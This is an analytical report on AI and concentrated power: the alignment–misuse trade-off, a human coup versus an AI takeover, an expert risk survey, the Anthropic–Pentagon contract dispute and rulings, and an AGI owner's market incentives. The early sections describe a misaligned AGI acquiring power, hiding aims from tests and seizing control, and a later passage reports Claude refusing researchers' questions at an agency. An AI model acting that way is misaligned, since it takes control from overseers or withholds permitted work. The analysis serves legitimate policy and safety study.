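Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, so it could help an AI-enabled coup succeed if the user intends one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents this as a possible dilemma. The paper defines AGI as a system that is better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work and that pursues its own goals or goals people give it.

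A misaligned AGI would have a reason to acquire power and resources, because they are useful for almost any goal. If it were capable enough, it might take control from humanity to keep people from interfering with its plans.

An aligned system, meaning one that does what the people in charge of it want, will help them dominate others if they want to. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI may have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who quote him, doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power.

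Better alignment would make an AI takeover less likely, but it could also give an owner trying to seize power a more reliable tool. Such an owner needs an AI that follows orders, and could not rely on a badly misaligned system to carry out a long plan or run a dictatorship on their behalf.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions whether an AI would usually gain much from extreme power when a moderate amount would do, since seizing power also has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than humans, and that some goals, such as creating as much pleasure as possible, have no natural stopping point. Even if Sharadin is right about AI, his objection does little to ease the concern about human owners, because many people in history have wanted extreme power.

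Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a trade-off between aligning AI and preventing its misuse, and that its severity depends on the circumstances. In principle, developers could align AI without making misuse more likely, but many current techniques and foreseeable improvements to them probably increase the risk. They think good governance is essential, along with technical work to make AI robust and keep it under control.

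Whether alignment would prevent a coup depends largely on whose intentions the AI follows. A developer could train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the developer's own chief executive. This would hinder a leader who later decided to seize power. But the company would still have the weights, so it could retrain the model or keep a version without the refusals. Alignment of this kind would prevent a coup only if the company's leaders could not undo it on their own.

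Even a sincere rule against coups would leave hard cases, such as who decides whether an order is lawful when a president and a court disagree. Davidson and colleagues consider three answers and find a danger in each. A model that follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules gives those people great power, especially if they never made their intentions public. If the model defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. A model that uses its own judgement might act on a loophole nobody anticipated. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models on a very large number of difficult cases, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

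The danger therefore remains, and may even grow, when the model obeys its owner and is secure against outsiders. The risk comes from the owner's control of the model, so solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove it.

### A human coup compared with an AI takeover

The two threats can look similar from outside because in both, AI systems gain control of weapons or institutions while appearing to do their jobs. But they have different causes, and better alignment affects them differently.

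| | Human coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the plan | A person or small group | An AI system with unintended goals |
| Origin of any hidden aim | Somebody puts it there on purpose | It emerges during training, against the developer's wishes |
| Relation between the AI and its owner | The AI follows the owner well enough to carry out the plan | The AI works against the owner |
| Effect of better alignment | A more reliable tool, unless the model refuses to help with a coup | A lower risk |
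| Who rules afterwards | The plotters, as long as the AI obeys them | The AI |

One objection to treating these threats separately is that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup also makes an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to give AI systems control of weapons or critical institutions, remove people who might refuse orders, and weaken the tests that might expose a hidden aim. Each step would help a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues accept that a deceptive AI could help a coup succeed and later seize power from the plotters.

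If this happened often, a human coup would be one more way to lose control of AI, and a sensible plotter might be too frightened to try. But a chief executive whose tests had found no problem, or who believed that a rival was about to seize power, might still take the risk. If the AI really were loyal, no AI takeover would follow, and the result would be a dictator who could rely on AI workers to obey.

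Because the two threats overlap, some precautions help against both, such as human control of weapons and independent checks for hidden aims. Wider access to the best models is harder to judge, since it might make a coup less likely but also help criminals or hostile states.

### What 272 experts thought

No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the available probability estimates come from people's judgements. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

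Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual, and again assuming that those bodies would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

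Experts rated power centralisation 3.47 out of 5 for severity if nothing changed. It ranked fourth, just behind three risks tied at 3.49: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval about 12% to 25%), or 11% with practical precautions. When all the experts chose their three most worrying risks, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

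Saeri and colleagues defined the risk behind the 18% figure as AI-driven concentration of power and resources, especially among those who own or have access to powerful AI, that leads to greater inequality and an unfair distribution of benefits. A government could be responsible, and an expert could expect serious harm without expecting anybody to seize a country, so the 18% is not an estimate of how likely a company is to stage a coup.

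The threshold for catastrophe could also be met by very different outcomes, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert might think the financial loss quite likely and the collapse of democracy very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equally severe.

The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers. They were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Some had volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts' answers about power centralisation also varied widely, because they had little history to guide them.

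The ranking is more useful than the percentage because most of these biases would affect many of the 24 risks, and power centralisation still came close to the top on both severity and concern. The experts' reasons are also relevant to what alignment can achieve. They cited the advantages of scale in computing and said that the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards inside a model cannot solve such problems, and that competition policy, labour protections and better governance are needed.

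## Have commercial developers turned their AI to military use?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have all openly signed contracts with the American military, and OpenAI and Google first dropped their own rules restricting such work. The models in those contracts fell well short of AGI, so the contracts cannot show what an owner of AGI would do. They are still the best available evidence on whether a developer would want to put its AI to military use.

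A company's technology can reach a war because the company sells it to a state, a state presses or compels the company to provide it, or the company itself makes a decision that affects the fighting. A sale suggests that the owner wants military business, while pressure suggests that the demand comes from the state and that a different private owner might have faced it too. The company exercises military power of its own only when it makes the decision itself, which is what people who fear a private owner of AGI usually have in mind.

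The clearest example of such a decision involves satellites, not AI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army has relied on since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, where Starlink did not work. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to switch it on there, and he refused. He later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war".

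Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had cut off coverage the drones were already using, but Isaacson corrected this after publication. Musk also said that American sanctions on Crimea ruled out the service there, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it. The American government could therefore have made the decision itself, but left it to him.

Reuters published a more serious allegation in July 2025. Citing three people familiar with the order, it reported that Musk had told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

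Musk could do all this without an army because he controlled a service that an army could not quickly replace and that he could switch on or off remotely. A developer has the same kind of control over an AI model that runs on the developer's computers, but not over one that the military runs on its own computers. This difference later became important in court.

### How the promises changed

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use AI to find objects in drone footage, and Google signed on as a supplier. According to internal emails that The Intercept reported in 2018, the work was worth $15 million at first and might later be worth $250 million a year. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". After learning of the contract, thousands of employees signed a letter saying Google "should not be in the business of war", and about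 a dozen resigned.

Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

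Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" and weapons development as separate forbidden uses. The new version kept a rule against weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted rules easier to remember and apply, and that some national security uses fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones.

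In February 2025, Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

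| Policy | Wording before | Wording after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Users must not "develop or use weapons" or harm people; no mention of the military |
| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | No "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" is to injure people | Human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

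OpenAI's change let the army become a client but still barred it from using the product as a weapon, though it is hard to say whether helping to plan an operation counts as such use. Google's change went further. Its promise to follow international law does not rule out building weapons, since that law permits many of them.

Other developers also made their models available for military use. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. In the same month Anthropic announced that it would work with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

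### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic was already the developer most deeply involved in classified work. Dean Ball recalls in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that Anthropic negotiated a deal for classified use under President Biden and that the Trump administration expanded it in July 2025. Ball worked in that administration at the time, though not on the deal. Anthropic also wrote looser rules for the military than for its other customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

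The Pentagon then changed its terms. In the autumn of 2025 it was discussing with Anthropic whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked the company to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Musk's xAI quickly accepted that its model, Grok, would have no restrictions, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI announced an agreement for the use of its models on classified networks in late February 2026, the day after the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic. It named three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

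Lawfare's commentary argues that OpenAI's limits, though they sound like Anthropic's, are much weaker in the published contract wording. The limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the policy. The limit on surveillance covers only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. If this reading is right, OpenAI's limits mostly restate rules that its customer can change.

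The public knows little about what the military has done with these models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order in which three judges noted that in 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with various military operations. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, even after its talks with the company had collapsed. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains what Claude did. Support for an operation could mean summarising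 documents or choosing targets.

### Why Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Most of the facts in it were undisputed, although Anthropic had brought the case.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons and that a mistake could be grave. His worry about surveillance was partly legal. AI makes it possible to watch people in ways that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" might permit far more than legislators had intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

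Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's main negotiator, objected that Anthropic wanted to constrain the military beyond what the law required. He also said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael later described this as a demand for an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits themselves. But if only the supplier can grant exceptions to a limit, the supplier has a say in operations, perhaps during an emergency, and a commander could reasonably dislike that.

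Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel supply, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

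On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that access.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

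Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. The company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least twenty times as much. This is Anthropic's own estimate, but it explains where the pressure came from. The company could have afforded to lose the military as a customer, but it feared losing its other customers who sold to the military.

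Yet the government still wanted Anthropic's AI. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letters, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

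### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which is why two courts heard the case and could reach opposite results.

Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 out of concern that military computer systems could be attacked through a global supply chain. The secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. The statute defines the danger as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is similar but refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", and it also covers extracting data and otherwise manipulating a product. A supplier challenges a decision under § 4713 directly in the federal appeals court in Washington,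 the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Who decided the case | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson, Washington |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to Katsas and Rao; yes, according to Henderson |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
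| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael had warned in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once the Pentagon's systems had a copy of the model, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It could only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers would test before anyone used it. The two limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

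The government then cited a different danger, that a future model might contain hidden flaws that tests would miss. This concern isn't foolish in general, since it resembles the fear of secret loyalties. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. The only difference was "trust", which the Pentagon said it had lost partly because of the company's behaviour in the press.

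Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. She also concluded that it had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand and had used § 3252 well beyond its purpose. She found it hard to reconcile the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which treats a company as essential to national security, with the designation, which treats it as a danger. Her ruling did not prevent the Pentagon from buying its AI from another company.

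The D.C. Circuit had leaned towards the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against courts interfering in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

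On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It held that § 4713 covers a supplier whose product might fail when soldiers need it, even if the supplier means no harm.

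Steptoe reports that the majority cited as evidence an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a statement by Anthropic that its terms ruled out an operation the military was considering. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The refusals Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that after an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in one operation, Amodei told the Pentagon, before the blacklisting, that the company had no objection to that use.

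The government had by then dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every AI developer trains and updates its models, so by this reasoning a secretary could probably exclude any supplier whose terms he found too restrictive.

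Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she thought the statute was about suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, and that its history concerned hostile states. She distinguished such suppliers from a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

According to Steptoe, the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. But the two rulings conflict on free speech, because Lin found unlawful retaliation and the appeals court's majority found none.

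On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. According to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026), former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

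The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks it will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a forecast on (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

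In the meantime, the designation stands. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He described its terms as forbidding battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits in Lin's account, and did not explain the difference. He may have been describing other versions of the terms, or stating the dispute in the way that best suited the Pentagon.

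### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic. Voters elect a president and a legislature, who decide, under the law, when and how the country fights. Nobody elected Amodei, and if his company is allowed to forbid a lawful use because it thinks the law is out of date, another company could forbid a different use for worse reasons. Anyone who fears that a private owner of AGI will make decisions for everybody should be uncomfortable rejecting this argument, because a company's refusal to supply autonomous weapons is also a private decision about a public matter, even if one agrees with it.

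The case also raises a practical concern, because soldiers plan around the tools they have. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy* compares Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the military a fighter jet with a list of things the military may not bomb.

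The aircraft comparison is a good one and supports both sides. It would be strange for an aircraft maker to attach such a list. But if the air force signed a contract with the list attached and flew the planes for a year, it could not fairly call the maker a saboteur for pointing to the list. It could refuse to renew the contract and buy other planes. The two limits on Claude had been in place throughout the Pentagon's use of it, and in that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

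The best case for Anthropic is that its limits were open and written into a contract, and that the Pentagon had other suppliers. A company that states a limit in advance, instead of hiding it inside its model, doesn't deceive its customer and lets the customer decide whether to buy. If a state can ruin a supplier for stating limits openly, suppliers will learn to keep quiet about the dangers of their products, which they often know best. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argues that the Pentagon wanted to punish an uncooperative company and had no legitimate security concern. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

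Anthropic's case is weaker if its limits really did require the military to ask permission in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon weakened its own case by ordering contractors to break off unrelated business with Anthropic. Refusing to buy Claude would have protected soldiers from any unreliability, and the order did nothing more for their safety.

People on the Pentagon's side concede much of this. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and the Washington Examiner's writer accepts that Anthropic may choose its customers. Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. So the two sides largely agree that either the company or the state may refuse to do business, and that the other should not be able to force it. On that view, the Pentagon was entitled to end the contract but wrong to try to punish the company.

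This still leaves nobody accountable for the limits. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues that industry self-regulation has been unreliable, and blames Congress for failing to legislate. A law forbidding fully autonomous weapons or restricting AI surveillance would bind every supplier and every defense secretary. Without such a law, the limits depend on which company holds the contract, and the military can replace a company that insists on them.

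### Did the owners seek military use, or did the state draw them in?

Developers appear to have opened their AI to military use before the government pressed them to. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. The Pentagon began demanding that Anthropic allow all lawful uses only in the autumn of 2025. There is no public evidence that anyone compelled OpenAI or Google. They cited reasons including national security and competition with other countries, and they stood to gain a large customer. Anthropic was also a willing supplier, selling to intelligence and defence agencies in 2024 and winning classified work before its rivals. The simplest explanation is that these companies wanted the business, though officials may have pressed them in private.

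In the early years, the main obstacle for commercial developers was opposition from their own employees. Employee protests led Google to end its part in Project Maven, and the Pentagon found other companies to continue it.

From late 2025 the government applied much more of the pressure. The companies were already suppliers by then, and the dispute was over who would set the terms. The government threatened to compel Anthropic, tried to cut it off from other customers and demanded an open-ended clause in every AI contract. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 also required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. This would make it much harder for an AI company to make a decision like Musk's in Crimea.

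The record supports the claim that private developers have a motive to seek military customers. It gives little support to the claim that a developer would use AI for military ends of its own. None of these AI companies is known to have done that. In the closest case, Starlink, Elon Musk refused to extend a service and may have withdrawn it, but he did not attack anyone. A developer that wanted military power for itself would try to hide it, but it would also need weapons, and none of these companies is known to have an arsenal.

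All of this happened while several companies sold similar products. The Pentagon's technology chief said that by September 2026, roughly six months after the designation, his department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had been the only company with AGI, the Pentagon would have had nowhere to move the work. Anthropic's refusal would have been close to a veto over what the military could do, and the government would have had a far stronger reason to take control of the model by law.

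## What could a profit-seeking owner do with AGI in the market?

A company that owned AGI could sell access to it, as developers do with their models now. It could also keep its best model to itself and use it to write software, design drugs or run an insurance business, competing with firms that would otherwise have been its customers. The company could not use the computing time it sold, so an owner interested only in profit would compare how much each option would earn.

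### When does it pay to keep the model?

Suppose that an hour of computing time costs the owner $10 to run. If the owner sells it, it earns the price minus that cost. But a customer who competes with one of the owner's own products will also take some business away from it. Keeping the hour pays when

in-house profit > price − running cost − profit lost on the owner's own products.

The table applies this rule to three situations, using invented numbers.

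| Situation | Profit on the sale | Profit lost on own products | Net gain from selling | In-house profit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers sell similar models at $15 an hour | $5 | $0 | $5 | $4 | Sell |
| One developer has AGI, and an insurer offers $100 | $90 | $0 | $90 | $40 | Sell |
| One developer has AGI, and a competing software company offers $100 | $90 | $60 | $30 | $70 | Keep |

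If several companies sell AGI, refusing a customer achieves nothing, because the customer buys from someone else. A sole owner sells to an insurer because the insurer knows the business better and can pay more for AGI than the owner could earn by selling insurance itself. It refuses to sell to a software company because it can do that work itself and the sale would help a competitor.

Even then, the owner would sell the hour if the price were high enough. If the software company could earn $180 from the hour, the owner could charge $170 and gain 170 − 10 − 60 = $100, which beats the $70 from keeping it. Economists call this the single monopoly profit argument, and it gives good reason to doubt that a monopolist always wants to shut competitors out. The argument is weaker if the owner cannot tell how much each customer would pay, or if a customer could use the model's answers to train a competing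 model. It also requires the customer to make better use of the hour than the owner can.

AGI would weaken that last condition. The insurer outbids the owner because it employs actuaries and lawyers, and an AI that can do most intellectual work could supply much of their expertise. If the owner's profit from running its own insurance business rose above $90 an hour, the owner would earn more by selling insurance than by selling AI to insurers. It would still need licences, capital and customers' trust.

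The owner would probably use AGI for its own projects and also sell access to it. It would start with its most profitable projects, then sell the remaining hours of AGI work once selling them earned more than the next project would. It might also sell an older model and keep the newest for itself. Keeping a model in-house is less attractive when the owner has only a short lead over competitors. Open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so an owner that needed a year to build an insurance business could find its competitors using equally good AI by the time the business opened.

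SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, has faced a similar choice over its chips. It trains its own Grok models but also rents computing power to competitors. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), the start-up Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) describes larger agreements with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX presumably expects to earn more from renting out those chips than from using them for Grok. But after the first three months of the Reflection deal, either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take the chips back if they became more valuable in-house.

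### Why there might be few sellers

Keeping the model is profitable only if customers have no alternative supplier. Korinek and Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) why AI could end up with very few suppliers. Training a leading model is expensive, adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and serving one more customer costs little. The same model can also write code, check contracts and plan holidays, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries.

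Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $20 a year. To cover both in one year, a developer with 10 million customers has to charge each $120, while one with 100 million has to charge only $30. If the larger developer charges $30, the smaller one has to find money elsewhere or leave the market.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. If developers together earn $60 billion a year above running costs and each must spend $10 billion a year on training, six can break even. If those earnings double and training costs triple, only four can. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster.

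They also compare AI with digital platforms, where years of fierce competition often ended with one or two survivors. Both industries have large economies of scale, and in both, habit favours the market leader. But a social network becomes more useful when a user's friends join, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other users.

The effect of data is harder to assess. More users produce more data, which may improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of better models, and they cite work by Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if extra data soon stops helping much. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this feedback loop at different strengths to find when a market of several competitors tips to a single winner. A simulation can show that tipping is possible, but not whether real user data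 is valuable enough to cause it.

These forces have acted more slowly than seemed likely in 2023. In September of that year, the first version of Korinek and Vipra's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead and OpenAI had most of the business. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. But sales had spread among developers more slowly than capability. OpenAI and Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the market at the end of 2023, and a year later Korinek and Vipra still described OpenAI as having a significant lead in users and revenue.

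Competition between models can also hide their developers' dependence on the same suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which developers use for AI. They warn that a cloud company with its own models could put a rival developer that depends on its computers at a disadvantage. But a company that owns several stages of production may charge less, because it adds one profit margin instead of several.

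A large market share does not prove that a company can overcharge, since the company may have a better product. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, therefore argues for judging market power one market at a time.

### What holds prices down

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a syllable. Quartz (2026) reports that in July Grok 4.5 cost $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A job with 10 million tokens of input and 2 million of output would cost $32 with Grok and $100 with Claude. Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", though he had a commercial interest in saying so.

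OpenAI's cheapest models have become much cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6 in July, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 in December, though the two models may not be comparable despite the shared name. Other customers face higher prices, because OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5 mini on 11 December and the replacement it recommends costs $1 and $5, up from $0.25 and $2. The replacement is more capable, but companies that were satisfied with GPT-5 mini will not be able to keep using it.

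Such a customer can switch to another provider, which for simple uses may take little more than a few software changes. Switching is harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further on its own data. Fine-tuned versions of the retiring models will stop working on the same day.

Customers can also switch to open-weight models. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these models accounted for 29% of the traffic in July 2026 through a Vercel service that connects software to many models. The share is probably lower for business as a whole, because users of such a service have already made switching easy for themselves, and the figure measures traffic rather than spending. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports that Microsoft has released low-cost models of its own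 and was considering hosting DeepSeek, a very cheap Chinese model.

A company may even give a model away. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta's free Llama models did not undercut its main business, which was advertising on its social networks. A competitor that depends on selling AI has to match that price or offer something better.

Government bans could remove some of this competition, because the most advanced open-weight models come from China. After an investigation, two US House committees concluded that America had no open model that could compete on price and performance, and proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Such a ban would make it easier for American developers to raise prices for federal agencies and contractors.

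### What happened to Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to keep supplying models to Cursor, which now belonged to a competitor, SpaceX. Cursor is a tool that helps programmers write code with AI, and OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and the purchase closed on 14 August. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a product to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among others.

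Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones, including Astra, its next flagship. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the platform, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for.

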